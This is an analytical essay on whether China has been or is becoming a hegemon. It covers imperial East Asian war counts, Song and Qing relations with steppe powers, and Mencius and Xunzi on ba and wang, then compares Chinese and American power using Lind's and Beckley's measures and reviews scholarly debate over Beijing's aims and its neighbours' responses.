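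In 1540 the Ming gathered about 100,000 soldiers on the border to settle a dispute over the Vietnamese throne. The ruler Mạc Đăng Dung and forty officials crawled across the border bareheaded to submit, and the army went home. This was coercion, although hardly anyone fought. A long peace may mean that the weaker state accepts its place, or that it fears being attacked if it resists.

A third explanation, from Victoria Hui's *East Asia’s Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, seems to fit the record best. Hui argues that China's neighbours were too weak to challenge it, but campaigns in Korea and Vietnam could bankrupt the treasury and drive peasants to revolt. Each dynasty therefore learned to settle for ceremonies instead of ruling these neighbours. The Sui, for example, invaded Korea repeatedly between 598 and 614, and those failures helped bring the dynasty down.

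### How often they fought

Kang's book *East Asia Before the West* (2010) counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841: the Ming invasion of Vietnam and the Japanese invasion of Korea. The count leaves out the Manchu attacks on Korea because the Manchus did not yet rule China. Kang and colleagues later coded the Qing intervention in Vietnam in 1788–89 as an interstate war, which would make a third. Three wars in almost five centuries is still very few by European standards.

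The later data come from a Vietnamese court history that officials began to compile in 1859. The history rarely gives casualties, so Kang and colleagues could not use the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Instead, they counted an incident as a war if it was an attempt at conquest or involved a major mobilisation, and as a skirmish if it was local. They coded 279 incidents from 1365 to 1789:

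| Type of conflict | Incidents | Years with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interstate war | 69 | 39 |
| Border skirmish | 18 | 15 |
| Internal revolt | 100 | 56 |
| Contest for the throne | 89 | 64 |
| No Vietnamese dynasty involved | 3 | 3 |

More than two-thirds of the incidents were internal, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the Vietnamese court worried more about rebels than about China. The article's text gives 27 years of interstate war, not 39. It also says that China features in 8.4% of entries, but that figure is China's share of all the participants listed, and most incidents have two. If no incident lists China more than once, China took part in 47 of the 279, or about 17%. That is more than Champa's 30 or Laos's 6, so China was Vietnam's most frequent foreign opponent. Most of the interstate fighting dates from the Ming invasion and occupation, which is consistent with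 one terrible war followed by a long calm.

The data cannot show that hierarchy caused the calm. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, China and Vietnam had a hierarchical relationship throughout the period, so there are no years without hierarchy for comparison.

Johnston's count is very different, with 308 external wars in the Ming's 276 years, or 1.12 a year. Kang's first count of Chinese wars came from a chronology published by the Chinese army's press, and Johnston used a similar compilation, so they disagree less about the records than about which opponents to include. Johnston includes all of them, and most of the Ming's wars were against Mongols and other peoples to the north and west, or against pirates. In the Association for Asian Studies' *East Asian International Relations Peaceful and Stable for Centuries*, Kang describes both stable relations among the four main states and endemic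 conflict on the steppe frontier.

The remaining question is whether the frontier should count. A critic in a Harvard Journal of Asiatic Studies forum on Kang's book argues that its framework is still Eurocentric. The critic also points to violence against frontier and indigenous peoples. Peter Perdue's *China Marches West* (2005) describes the worst case. The Qing fought the Zunghars, a Mongol people with their own state in Central Asia, from 1690 until the late 1750s, and the Qianlong emperor eventually ordered his generals to exterminate them. The nineteenth-century historian Wei Yuan estimated that smallpox killed 40% of Zunghar households, Qing troops killed 30% and 20% fled. Qing armies completed the conquest of what is now Xinjiang in 1759, and the region is still part of China.

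Any assessment of Chinese hegemony has to include these wars with the steppe peoples, who were the most able to resist. The Ming plainly dominated Korea and Ryukyu, but they would fail Mearsheimer and Byun's test for a regional hegemon because they could not reliably defeat the Mongols. They also bought peace from nomads with large gifts, which both sides called tribute.

### Emperors with equals and emperors from outside

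Some Chinese emperors did not claim to be supreme. The Song dynasty shared northern China with the Liao, a state founded by the Khitan people of the steppe. After years of war, the two made peace in January 1005. The Song agreed to send the Liao 100,000 ounces of silver and 200,000 bolts of silk every year. The two rulers recognised each other as emperors and addressed each other as brothers. In 1042 the Liao threatened another war, and the Song added 100,000 ounces of silver and 100,000 bolts of silk to the yearly payment. The peace lasted more than a century, and the payments cost the Song much less than fighting would have.

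The Song's position worsened when the Jurchens, a people from Manchuria, destroyed the Liao and took northern China. Under a settlement of 1141–42, the Song emperor paid the Jurchen court 250,000 ounces of silver and 250,000 bolts of silk a year and accepted investiture as its vassal. The tribute ceremonies continued, but China's emperor now held the inferior position. The settlement strongly supports Wang's argument in *Explaining the Tribute System* that unequal power produced hierarchy and equal power produced diplomatic equality. Shared ideas about rank shaped the language of these treaties, but military power determined which ruler ranked higher.

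Mongol and Manchu rule raises a different problem for the idea of a single Chinese hegemon, because both began with conquest from outside China. Kublai Khan, who completed the Mongol conquest of China, claimed authority over the whole empire that his grandfather Genghis Khan had founded. He used Chinese resources to invade Japan, Vietnam and Java, all without lasting success. The Manchu Qing dynasty governed its Mongol, Tibetan and Central Asian subjects through a separate office. Qing emperors presented themselves to Mongols as khans and to Tibetans as patrons of Buddhism.

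Imperial China is more accurately described as several hegemons in succession, with gaps when there was none, than as a single hegemon. A hegemon is an actor, and the actors who ruled as emperor had different homelands, armies and foreign policies, and sometimes gained the office by destroying the previous holder. In the 907 years from the treaty of 1005 to the end of the Qing in 1912, the Ming was the only native dynasty that ruled China without recognising a northern ruler as its equal or superior, and it lasted 276 years, or 30% of the period. There is still a reasonable argument for continuity in the office and the way of governing. Both conquering dynasties took the title of emperor, employed Chinese officials and claimed the approval of heaven, and the Ming wrote an official history of the Mongol dynasty as one of their legitimate predecessors.

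### Ba and wang

Chinese thinkers were arguing about force and consent long before the Ming. In the seventh century BC, the strongest feudal lord led the others in the name of a weak Zhou king, much as Sparta led its league. He was called the *ba*, usually translated as "hegemon". Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, contrasted the *ba*, who uses force and pretends to be benevolent, with the *wang*, or true king, who rules by virtue. He argued that people submit to a *ba* because they are too weak to resist, but submit to a *wang* gladly.

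Xunzi, a Confucian of the next century, judged the *ba* less harshly. He thought such a ruler lacked the virtue of a true king (*wang*) but kept his promises, so his allies trusted him. He ranked the *ba* above a ruler who relied on strength alone. The Chinese political scientist Yan Xuetong builds on this ranking in *Ancient Chinese Thought, Modern Chinese Power* (2011). Yan translates *wang* as "humane authority" and wants China to aim for it by governing well at home and being a more reliable friend than the United States. He still considers military and economic strength essential, and thinks morality makes a strong state's leadership easier to accept.

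Hui, in *When Anti Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism*, cites Yan's earlier claim that the Confucian idea of benevolence will make international society more civilised. Hui warns against a Chinese exceptionalism presented as homogeneous. History supports the warning, since emperors who claimed to rule by virtue also annexed Vietnam and exterminated the Zunghars. The Ming defence of Korea in the 1590s came closer to Yan's ideal, although it also served Chinese security.

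The two words still affect how Chinese and foreign officials understand each other. The modern Chinese word for hegemony, *baquan*, contains *ba* and implies bullying. A Chinese leader who rejects *baquan* is therefore rejecting domination by force, but not necessarily a predominance that other states are supposed to welcome.

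## How much power China has now compared with other states

China manufactures more than any other country, but the United States spends about three times as much as China on its armed forces and issues the world's main reserve currency. Which country looks stronger depends on how much weight a measure gives to size, wealth and weapons. Many writers report that China trails the United States without saying how close a state must come to compete.

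### Lind's thresholds

In *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), the political scientist Jennifer Lind uses history to set a threshold for great-power status. Scholars largely agree on which states were great powers between 1820 and 1990, and that Britain led in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. For each decade, Lind divides the other great powers' economic and military figures by the leader's, which yields 76 economic comparisons and 92 military ones. Lind calls the middle half of the results the normal range and uses its lower end as the threshold.

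| Measure (% of the leading state) | Threshold | Median | Top of normal range | China in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | 17 | 27 | 45 | 130 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8 | 15 | 28 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23 | 48 | 105 | 32 |
| Military personnel | 88 | 175 | 267 | 153 |

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Lind adjusts it for price differences between countries. Lind's second measure, the composite, is high only for countries that are both large and productive.

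Lind finds that these four measures each separate the great powers from other states, but GDP per person alone does not. Many small countries are rich, and the Soviet Union was a great power although its GDP per person never exceeded 37% of the American figure.

The thresholds are low. The typical great power had about a quarter of the leading state's GDP. Even the Soviet Union peaked at about 44% of US GDP, yet competing with it took up most of America's military and diplomatic effort for four decades. China can therefore be a dangerous competitor without overtaking the United States. Only China and the United States pass all four thresholds, so Lind concludes that the world is bipolar.

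Lind also calls China a superpower, meaning a state among the strongest in the world and far ahead of the next one down. China today exceeds the Soviet Union at its peak on every measure in the table except military spending. The Soviet Union spent 12–14% of its GDP on defence, whereas China spends an estimated 1.7–2%. If China raised its share to 5%, it would spend about $1 trillion a year at market exchange rates, roughly what the United States spent in 2024.

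The method is better at showing that China is a great power than at showing that other states are not. The normal range covers only the middle half of the historical comparisons, so about a quarter of the comparisons for acknowledged great powers fall below the threshold. The list of great powers also includes some weak cases, which lower the threshold. For example, it counts China as a great power from 1950 to 1990, although China's composite score in 1990 was only 2%. China's economic scores today are high enough to meet the threshold even with a stricter list, but its two military scores might not be, because both are below the median.

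### Why the measures disagree

China's statistics bureau put the country's 2025 GDP at $20.01 trillion, according to ECNS's *IMF upgrades China's growth forecast to 4.5%* (2026). DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* puts it at $41.2 trillion, compared with $30.8 trillion for the United States. The lower Chinese figure converts yuan into dollars at the market exchange rate. The higher one uses purchasing power parity, which values the same goods and services at the same price in both countries. Many things cost less in China, so this method roughly doubles its GDP. The American figure is the same under both methods because both use dollars.

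China accounts for 17% of world output at market exchange rates and 20% at purchasing power parity, while the United States accounts for 26% and 15%. These shares come from dividing the figures above by the world totals in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

DCReport considers purchasing power generally more useful for comparing economic power. It is the right measure for soldiers' pay or a warship built in a Chinese yard, which the government pays for at Chinese prices. But it is a poor guide to how much oil or foreign machinery China can afford, because those sell at world prices.

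Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) argues that GDP is misleading by either method because it doesn't subtract what a country has to spend on feeding, policing and governing its own people. Nineteenth-century China had a larger economy than Britain but still lost wars to it. Beckley wants to measure net resources, meaning a country's assets minus its liabilities, and uses GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a stand-in. Lind uses the same composite, but Beckley concludes from it that China lags far behind.

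The calculation for 2025 is simple. China has about 4.1 times as many people as the United States. At purchasing power, its GDP is 134% of the American figure, so its GDP per person is 134 ÷ 4.1, or about 33%. Multiplying 1.34 by 0.33 gives a composite score of 44%. At market rates, China has 65% of America's GDP and 16% of its GDP per person, for a score of only 10%. (By the same steps, Lind's GDP ratio of 130% would give about 40% for 2023 instead of 36%, which makes no difference to her conclusion.)

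| Measure | China as % of the United States, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| GDP at purchasing power | 134 |
| GDP at purchasing power, minus subsistence | 130 |
| GDP at market rates | 65 |
| Composite at purchasing power | 44 |
| Composite at market rates | 10 |

A score of 44% would put China above at least three-quarters of the historical cases, while 10% would put it just over the threshold. Lind's thresholds come from data adjusted for purchasing power, so 44% is the fairer score to compare with them. Still, the choice of exchange rate changes China's score far more than any disagreement between Lind and Beckley does.

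The second row of the table follows a more literal version of Beckley's idea. *The Balance of Power and War* describes surplus domestic product, which subtracts only what it costs to keep a population alive. At $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, that cost is about $1.5 trillion a year for China and $0.4 trillion for the United States. Subsistence takes less than 4% of China's output today, so it no longer explains why China's composite score should be so much lower than its GDP. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's 2018 book, gives another reason for the formula, which is that Beckley uses GDP per person as a proxy for military efficiency. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about how well armies fight, not a measured cost subtracted from output.

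The composite also has the odd property that a country can raise its score by giving away any small region whose income per person is less than half the national average. Lind makes the related point that averages hide the most advanced parts of an economy. Beijing and Shanghai together have about as many people as a medium-sized country and much higher incomes than the rest of China. A state can, as the Soviet Union did, build satellites and missiles with its best engineers while hundreds of millions of its people remain fairly poor.

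The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) overstates China's power. It averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. Because it measures quantity but not quality, it ranked the Soviet Union above the United States in the 1970s, when Soviet technology was falling behind. For 2012, it gave China about 22% of the world's capability and the United States about 14%, though few specialists believe China was that far ahead.

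*The Balance of Power and War* explains that Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel used machine learning to predict the winners of past military disputes from the components of the CINC, in an attempt to avoid choosing the weights themselves. Their measure, the probability that one particular state would beat another, is closer to what most people mean by power, but a model trained on past disputes may predict the next war poorly.

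### How fast the gap is changing

The IMF expects China's economy to grow by 4.5% in 2026 and America's by 2.3%, according to the Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026). If both economies kept growing at this pace, and exchange rates and relative prices stayed the same, China's GDP would match America's at market exchange rates in about 20 years. If China grew at 4%, the IMF's forecast for 2027, it would take about 26 years. Lind expects China's growth to eventually settle at 1–2%, as growth has in other countries after a long boom. In that case, China would not catch up unless America also slowed or the yuan rose.

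China's economy can grow faster than the American economy without narrowing the gap in dollars, because falling prices in China hold down the value of its output. Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026), which uses IMF projections from October 2025, puts the American lead in 2026 at $11.2 trillion at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, it puts China ahead by $11.7 trillion. Both gaps are slightly larger than in the 2025 figures above, so which country is pulling ahead depends on the measure used.

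### Where China leads and where it lags

Comparing states field by field is more informative than giving each a single score. The figures below come from the World Bank (manufacturing), the World Trade Organization (exports), the IMF (currency reserves), and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (military spending and nuclear warheads).

| Field | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
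| Value added in manufacturing, 2024 | about $4.7 trillion | about $2.9 trillion |
| Goods exports, 2024 | $3.6 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Military spending, 2024 | about $314 billion | $997 billion |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles, January 2025 | about 600 | about 3,700 |
| Currency's share of the world's reserves, September 2025 | about 2% | about 57% |

China's lead is clearest in manufacturing, where it accounts for more than a quarter of world output. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industry, has projected that this share could reach 45% by 2030, up from 6% in 2000. China is also the world's largest exporter, and by the Lowy Institute's count about 70% of economies traded more with China than with the United States in 2023. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found in 2024 that China published the most high-impact research papers in 57 of 64 critical technologies,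 though a country can lead in research without leading in products.

China has paid heavily for some of this industrial strength. In a 2025 Asia Times essay, the economics writer Noah Smith cites an estimate that subsidies and cheap loans to industry may total 4.4% of China's GDP. Many firms used the money to make the same goods, and competition wiped out their profits. Smith expects many carmakers and solar companies to fail, adding to the bad loans from the property crash. Local governments make this harder to fix, because each province wants to protect its own companies.

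China looks weaker when measured by profits than by output. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who think the United States is still the only superpower, reported in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that American firms earned 53% of the profits of the world's largest high-technology companies and Chinese firms only 6%. An American company that designs a phone, for example, may earn most of the profit from it even if the phone is assembled in China. Profits are a good measure of who controls a technology in peacetime, but in a long war, factories that can make drones and ships might matter more.

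The American lead in military spending is smaller than it appears in the table, because China pays its soldiers in yuan and leaves some items out of its budget. Lind cites an estimate that adjusting for purchasing power would add well over $100 billion to China's total. Adding even $100 billion would raise China's spending from 31% of America's to about 42%.

China's forces are strongest close to home. Its conventional ballistic missiles can hit targets throughout Asia, and only the United States has more satellites. Lind overstates the size of the Chinese navy, which has the most ships in the world but not the most tonnage. China's third aircraft carrier entered service in November 2025, while the United States has eleven, all larger. China has not fought a war since 1979, so nobody knows how well its forces would perform. Even so, Lind thinks the United States would have great difficulty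 projecting effective force into East Asia during a war.

China is weakest in finance and alliances. The government restricts the movement of money across its borders, which makes the yuan less attractive to foreign central banks. China has one formal ally, North Korea, while the United States has 31 in NATO, as well as Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines.

### One great power, two or several?

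Brooks and Wohlforth accept that China has narrowed the gap, and describe the present system as partly unipolar. They argue that modern weapons are too complex for a state to acquire quickly with money alone, and that only the United States can fight a major war far from its own region. They add that American allies increase American power, while China and Russia would struggle to help each other in the regions each cares about most. In the Belfer Center's *Stop Obsessing About China*, Beckley agrees that the United States will remain the sole superpower, as long as it does not overextend itself abroad or underinvest at home.

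Lind replies that requiring global reach would have disqualified the Soviet Union, which could not have won an air battle over the Mediterranean or a fleet battle in the Atlantic. Yet almost everyone calls the Cold War bipolar. This is a good argument that China can be a superpower without global reach, but it does not show that China and the United States are equal. China would be much stronger in a fight near Taiwan than in one near Hawaii. The world is bipolar if a pole only has to be able to force the leading state into a costly rivalry, but unipolar if a pole has to be able to act anywhere, because only the United States can do that.

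Others think the world is already multipolar. Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper argued in Foreign Policy in 2023 that capable middle powers will increasingly shape events. Lind agrees about their influence but does not count them as great powers. Four states come closest:

- **India** had a composite score of 6% in Lind's data. The rounded GDP figures for 2024 in Our World in Data's *Data update* would put it at about 8%, right on the threshold. Its military spending is no more than 10% of America's, well short of the required 23%.
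- **Russia** spent about 15% as much as the United States on its military in 2024 at market rates. At purchasing power, the International Institute for Strategic Studies puts Russian spending at about $460 billion, or 46% of the American figure.
- **Germany** has a large enough economy but a small army. Lind thought a major military build-up highly unlikely, but in 2025 Germany loosened its borrowing limits for defence and planned to spend 3.5% of GDP by 2029. On an economy of about $5 trillion, that would be 18% of what the United States spent in 2024.
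- **Japan** is in a similar position, with great-power wealth but only 5% of America's military spending and 18% of its personnel in Lind's data.

Russia is the hardest of these to dismiss. Lind adjusts GDP for purchasing power but not military spending, which helps to keep Russia off her list of great powers. She also cites its failure to defeat Ukraine, but the United States lost in Vietnam and remained a great power. Russia's economy is a better reason for doubt, since its composite score is only at the low end of the normal range. India is more likely than Russia to end bipolarity in the long run. China's composite score rose from 2% in 1990 to the 8% threshold in only twelve years.

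### Does China lead by default?

Smith concludes instead that China has become the leading power because the United States has squandered its best means of matching it, an alliance with Europe, India, Japan and South Korea. Together, they could have matched China's market and manufacturing. In Smith's view, Donald Trump's second administration has alienated many of these partners and damaged American manufacturing with tariffs, leaving the United States to face a country with four times its population.

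The comparison depends heavily on whether America's partners are counted with it. By IMF estimates, the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea together produced about $62 trillion in 2025 at market rates, three times as much as China. Smith is right that the United States cannot count on this total if its partners will not cooperate, but they do not become Chinese allies when they quarrel with Washington. Without the United States, they still produce about one and a half times as much as China, and several of them are rearming. If the United States loses influence, more states may act for themselves, which would be a step towards multipolarity.

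Smith also claims less for Chinese power than the phrase "Chinese century" suggests. In Smith's view, China is now too strong for the rest of the world to conquer, but not strong enough to conquer the world. Smith doubts that debt or an ageing population will bring China down soon, and considers a struggle to succeed Xi Jinping the more serious danger. China's fertility rate has fallen to about one child per woman, which would roughly halve each generation, but a large group of people now aged about 7 to 22 will support the workforce for years. Smith expects China to have more dependants per worker than the United States from about the mid-2040s, which is also when China's GDP would catch up with US GDP at market exchange rates if 2026 growth rates continued.

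### Dominant or single?

China dominates manufacturing and some supply chains. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles. When it restricted rare earth exports in 2025, American manufacturers had no quick replacement. In November the two governments agreed a one-year truce. It lowered American tariffs on Chinese goods, according to ECNS, and China suspended some of its own restrictions in return. Each state could hurt the other, as the United States has similar leverage through the dollar and advanced computer chips.

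China is not a hegemon, because it cannot set the rules that other major states follow. It does not pass Mearsheimer and Byun's test for a regional hegemon either. Keeping American ships away from its coast is easier than defeating Japan or a coalition of neighbours with American help. Smaller neighbours that depend on Chinese trade are less able to refuse China, and it may already be close to dominating some of them.

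China is not the world's only great power by these measures. Even the estimates most favourable to it leave the United States far above Lind's thresholds. China has a stronger claim to be the only great power in Asia, since no other Asian state passes all four thresholds. But the United States keeps about 80,000 troops in Japan and South Korea, so the region has two great powers.

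## Whether China seeks hegemony and how other states respond

A state strong enough to dominate its neighbours may not want to, or its attempt to do so may lead them to ally against it. Realists such as Mearsheimer expect a state's aims to grow with its power, whatever its leaders say. Other scholars have tested this on China, mostly by reading what the Communist Party tells its own members.

### What Chinese leaders say

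Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) make the best-known recent argument that China does not seek hegemony, in *What Does China Want?*. David Kang also argued that Vietnam accepted its lower rank under the Ming. The three analysed more than 12,000 articles from the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, and over 300 speeches by Xi, according to a review on the Sinica podcast's website. They also drew on speeches by other senior officials and on Qiushi, the Party's policy magazine.

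They used software to track China's stated goals over time, and read speeches closely to see what the wording meant in context. The analysis centres on three phrases:

- "Struggle" sounds warlike in English, but in these texts it overwhelmingly refers to problems at home, such as corruption and poverty.
- "The East is rising and the West is declining" appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles. Leaders mostly used it to argue for a stronger state at home.
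- "No intention to replace the United States" often follows the phrase about East and West when Xi uses it, though foreign commentators rarely quote it.

The article counts come from *What China Doesn't Want* (2025), the shorter version that Kang, Wong and Chan wrote for Foreign Affairs. They also report that Xi referred to the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, and that cooperation was the main theme. In 290 speeches by Xi and two foreign ministers, they found no stated wish to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

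Kang, Wong and Chan conclude that China is a status quo power whose aims are clear, old and limited. Its leaders care about borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and worry more about unrest at home than about expansion. Most of China's claims date back to the Qing or the republic that followed it. For example, a Chinese map of 1948 already showed most of the South China Sea as Chinese.

China's record on land borders supports this conclusion better than speeches do, because giving up territory is a sacrifice. In the 1960s China ceded more than 500 square kilometres near Mount Baekdu to North Korea, and in 1999 it settled its land border with Vietnam by treaty. The Qing dynasty ruled 13 million square kilometres at its height. China has since lost 3.6 million of those and today does not claim most of the lost land.

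### The replies

In 2026 the journal *International Security* published four letters about the study and a reply from Kang, Wong and Chan, under the title *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, wrote one of the letters. The other three came from Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, from Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, and from Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou.

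Doshi's letter questions the study's method. In *We want to know what China wants*, Minran Liu, a lecturer at the University of Queensland, sums up the critics' complaint that Kang, Wong and Chan chose their evidence in a way that makes it easy to mistake a failure to find signs of ambition for evidence that China has none. Liu adds that the other side has the same problem, because if China's arms, its anger at American deployments and even its fear of containment all count as signs of ambition, nothing could count as evidence against it.

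Ghiselli and Hall object to counting how often a term appears. They argue that Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms, so a search for its name misses those attacks. *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (Scobell and He, 2026) gives an example from China's national security white paper of May 2025, which accuses "some countries" of waging tariff, trade and technology wars against China and plainly means the United States. The 176 speeches that name the United States may therefore be an unusually polite sample.

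Other readings of the People's Daily suggest that this problem is serious. Hope (2026), in *Party Messaging Belies International Outreach*, read almost 40 articles on the United States, its allies and other Western democracies from two weeks in January 2026. Coverage of American politics was entirely negative, and articles repeatedly accused the United States of hegemonic thinking. The period was short and included the American raid that captured Venezuela's president. But a Wilson Center study of 1,776 editorials about America from 2004 to 2023 found that criticism became more aggressive from about 2018. China can be hostile to the United States without wanting to replace it, so these findings weaken the claim about cooperation more than the claim about limited aims.

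Gruffydd-Jones makes the more basic objection that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang, Wong and Chan concede in the original article that they cannot know whether the stated goals are sincere. But they argue that schools teach children the same goals, so these are at least what the government wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that a government may not believe what it teaches.

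How much China's denials should count depends on how likely it would be to make them if it did want hegemony. Suppose a China with limited aims would be 95% likely to deny seeking hegemony, and a China that wanted it would be 90% likely to. Someone who started with even odds should then put the chance of limited aims at only about 51%. A reader's comment on the newsletter Pekingnology makes the same point about imperial Japan, which presented its conquests as a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West. Pekingnology argues that repeating a promise to 1.4 billion people makes it harder to break. That is true, but a government that controls the press can also explain why a particular war doesn't break the promise.

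The Chinese word for hegemony, *baquan*, implies domination by force, which further weakens China's denials because condemning *baquan* does not rule out a leadership that others accept willingly. Chinese leaders have condemned "hegemonism" since at least 1974, as Small Wars Journal notes, and Xi did so again in September 2025. Officials also speak of China "advancing towards the center of the world stage" by 2049, which the Center for Strategic Translation describes as one of the rare statements of what China's revival would mean for other countries.

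China's conduct is better evidence of what it seeks. One of the 2026 letters argues that even if China's goals have not changed, its leaders act faster and take more risks as its power grows. Denny Roy of the East-West Center made a similar case earlier in Asia Times, saying that China's recent new territorial claims, mostly in Bhutan, are small only because its old ones were already vast. China now enforces those old claims with artificial islands in the South China Sea, patrols near the Japanese-held Senkaku Islands and military pressure on Taiwan. Its domestic aims can also cause trouble abroad, as when it punished Australian exporters after Australia asked for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19.

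Kang, Wong and Chan defended their view in *China’s ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* in January 2026, before the letters appeared. They accept that China bullies its neighbours, but say that its island bases threaten no country's existence. They regard Taiwan as a special case, not the first of several targets. They may well be right that China has no further targets, but Taiwan has about 23 million people and its own elected government. Their claim that the rest of the region has agreed that Taiwan is Chinese is too strong. The United States only "acknowledges" China's position, and Japan says it understands and respects that position.

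Even if their account of China's aims is right, it does not rule out regional hegemony, since a state can meet Mearsheimer and Byun's test without wanting to annex anyone. Roy expects China to seek a veto over its neighbours' policies, like the one the Soviet Union had over Finland's foreign policy in the Cold War. Friedman (2026), in *How Far Do Beijing’s Ambitions Reach?*, thinks China wants to be "first among equals", with priority but without a hegemon's burdens, and distinguishes this from hegemony. Schroeder used the same phrase to define a hegemon, so the disagreement is partly about what "hegemony" means.

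### Doshi's long game

Doshi (2021) argues in *The long game* that since the end of the Cold War, China has followed a strategy to displace the United States. A hegemon controls other states by coercing them, rewarding them and persuading them that it has a right to lead. A rising state first has to weaken the hegemon's control over it, and can then build its own control over others. Doshi says China did this first in Asia and has now begun to do it worldwide.

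| Period | Strategy | What changed Chinese leaders' view of the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989–2008 | Blunt American power over China, mainly in Asia | The Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made it seem more threatening |
| 2008–2016 | Build the basis for hegemony in Asia | The financial crisis made it seem weaker |
| Since 2016 | Blunt and build worldwide | Brexit, Donald Trump's election and later the pandemic made the West seem to be in decline |

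Doshi collected memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials, some of which describe closed meetings. The Party ranks its statements, from the "line" down to "guidelines" and "policies", and Doshi traces how these statements changed. These sources are closer to planning than newspaper articles. Doshi also compares them with what China did. In the first period, for instance, the navy invested in mines, missiles and submarines, which could keep American ships away, and in the second it turned to aircraft carriers.

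If the strategy succeeded, American troops would leave Japan and South Korea, China would take Taiwan, and neighbours would defer to it. Doshi expects "partial hegemony" further away, over parts of the developing world.

The timing fits Doshi's theory, but economic growth could explain it more simply. China's economy was more than four times as large in dollars in 2008 as in 1998, so the country could afford carriers that had previously been too expensive, whatever its leaders thought of American decline. Doshi, like Kang, also has to choose which of the Party's many texts to trust. The Chinese scholar Wang Jisi, whom Doshi quotes among the sceptics, doubts that any one strategy could cover all of China's interests.

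Scobell and He take a position between Doshi's and Kang's. They think China's leaders have regional and global ambitions, but that these come from a fear that the United States wants to break up the country and end Party rule. A frightened government can be as dangerous to its neighbours as an ambitious one, but it may respond differently to threats. A stronger American military presence would restrain China if Doshi is right, but if Scobell and He are right, it might also confirm the fear behind China's military build-up.

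### Two routes to global influence

*China Has Two Paths To Global Domination* (Sullivan and Brands, 2020) describes how China might become the leading power if it wanted to. Jake Sullivan became President Biden's national security adviser in January 2021. One path is to dominate the western Pacific first. China would push American forces back beyond the island chain from Japan to the Philippines, gain a veto over its neighbours' choices, and project power further afield from this secure base. The United States did something similar in the Americas.

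Sullivan and Brands doubt that China can copy the American example. The United States never had a neighbour like Japan, which is strong and allied to an even stronger power, and never faced as many regional rivals as China does. A Lowy Institute article adds that India, Russia, Vietnam and the two Koreas would also resist. Even so, much of China's recent conduct fits this route, including the island bases and patrols that Roy lists. In December 2025, after the United States announced a record $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, Chinese forces held two days of exercises around the island.

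The other route would bypass the American position in Asia. China would accept a military stalemate in the western Pacific and seek influence through trade, technology and international institutions. This depends on the belief that economic power now matters more than military power. The Belt and Road Initiative, which finances ports, railways and power plants abroad, fits this route. China is also trying to write Party principles into the documents of international bodies and win senior posts in them, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025*. In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi announced a Global Governance Initiative.

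Kang, Wong and Chan attribute the same conduct to domestic motives. They say that the Belt and Road gave work to construction industries with too much capacity, and that China's role at the United Nations grew partly because the United States withdrew. Kuo (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, quotes Da Wei of Tsinghua University, who thinks China has neither the appetite nor the capability to fill the gap. But even if China gained influence without planning to, it still has that influence, and its leaders may come to value it.

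Sullivan and Brands think China is trying both routes at once, and the two can interfere with each other. Ramming a Philippine ship may help China control a reef, but it makes Chinese promises of partnership less convincing to other governments.

### Arming, aligning and hedging

States that fear a stronger state can balance against it by arming themselves or forming a coalition. They can also hedge by staying on good terms with both that state and its rival, so that they can live with whichever prevails. China's neighbours do both, but those in maritime or border disputes with China have moved furthest towards balancing.

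Japan has changed most. In December 2022 its government planned to raise defence spending from about 1% of GDP to 2% by 2027 and to buy missiles that could hit bases in other countries. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law could allow its forces to fight. China told its citizens not to visit Japan, stopped seafood imports and, in January 2026, banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses. Takaichi's government kept to its position and reached the spending target early. North Korea and American pressure also explain some of this spending, but not why Japan is putting missiles on the islands nearest Taiwan.

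The Philippines shows how quickly a country can change sides. In 2020 Sullivan and Brands counted it among the states that China had partly won over. Rodrigo Duterte, its president at the time, had played down the dispute over the South China Sea, hoping for Chinese investment. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, gave American forces access to four more bases in February 2023, bringing the total to nine. In March 2024 a Chinese coast guard ship fired a water cannon at a boat supplying a Philippine outpost, injuring several sailors. The following month the Philippines received its first supersonic anti-ship missiles from India, and in July it signed an agreement that lets Japanese troops train on its territory.

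In 2020 China began restricting trade in Australian goods such as barley, wine and coal. In September 2021 Australia joined the United States and Britain in AUKUS, an agreement to supply it with nuclear-powered submarines. China had lifted nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024, and Australia kept the submarine plan. But the first submarine will not arrive until the 2030s, and China is still Australia's largest trading partner.

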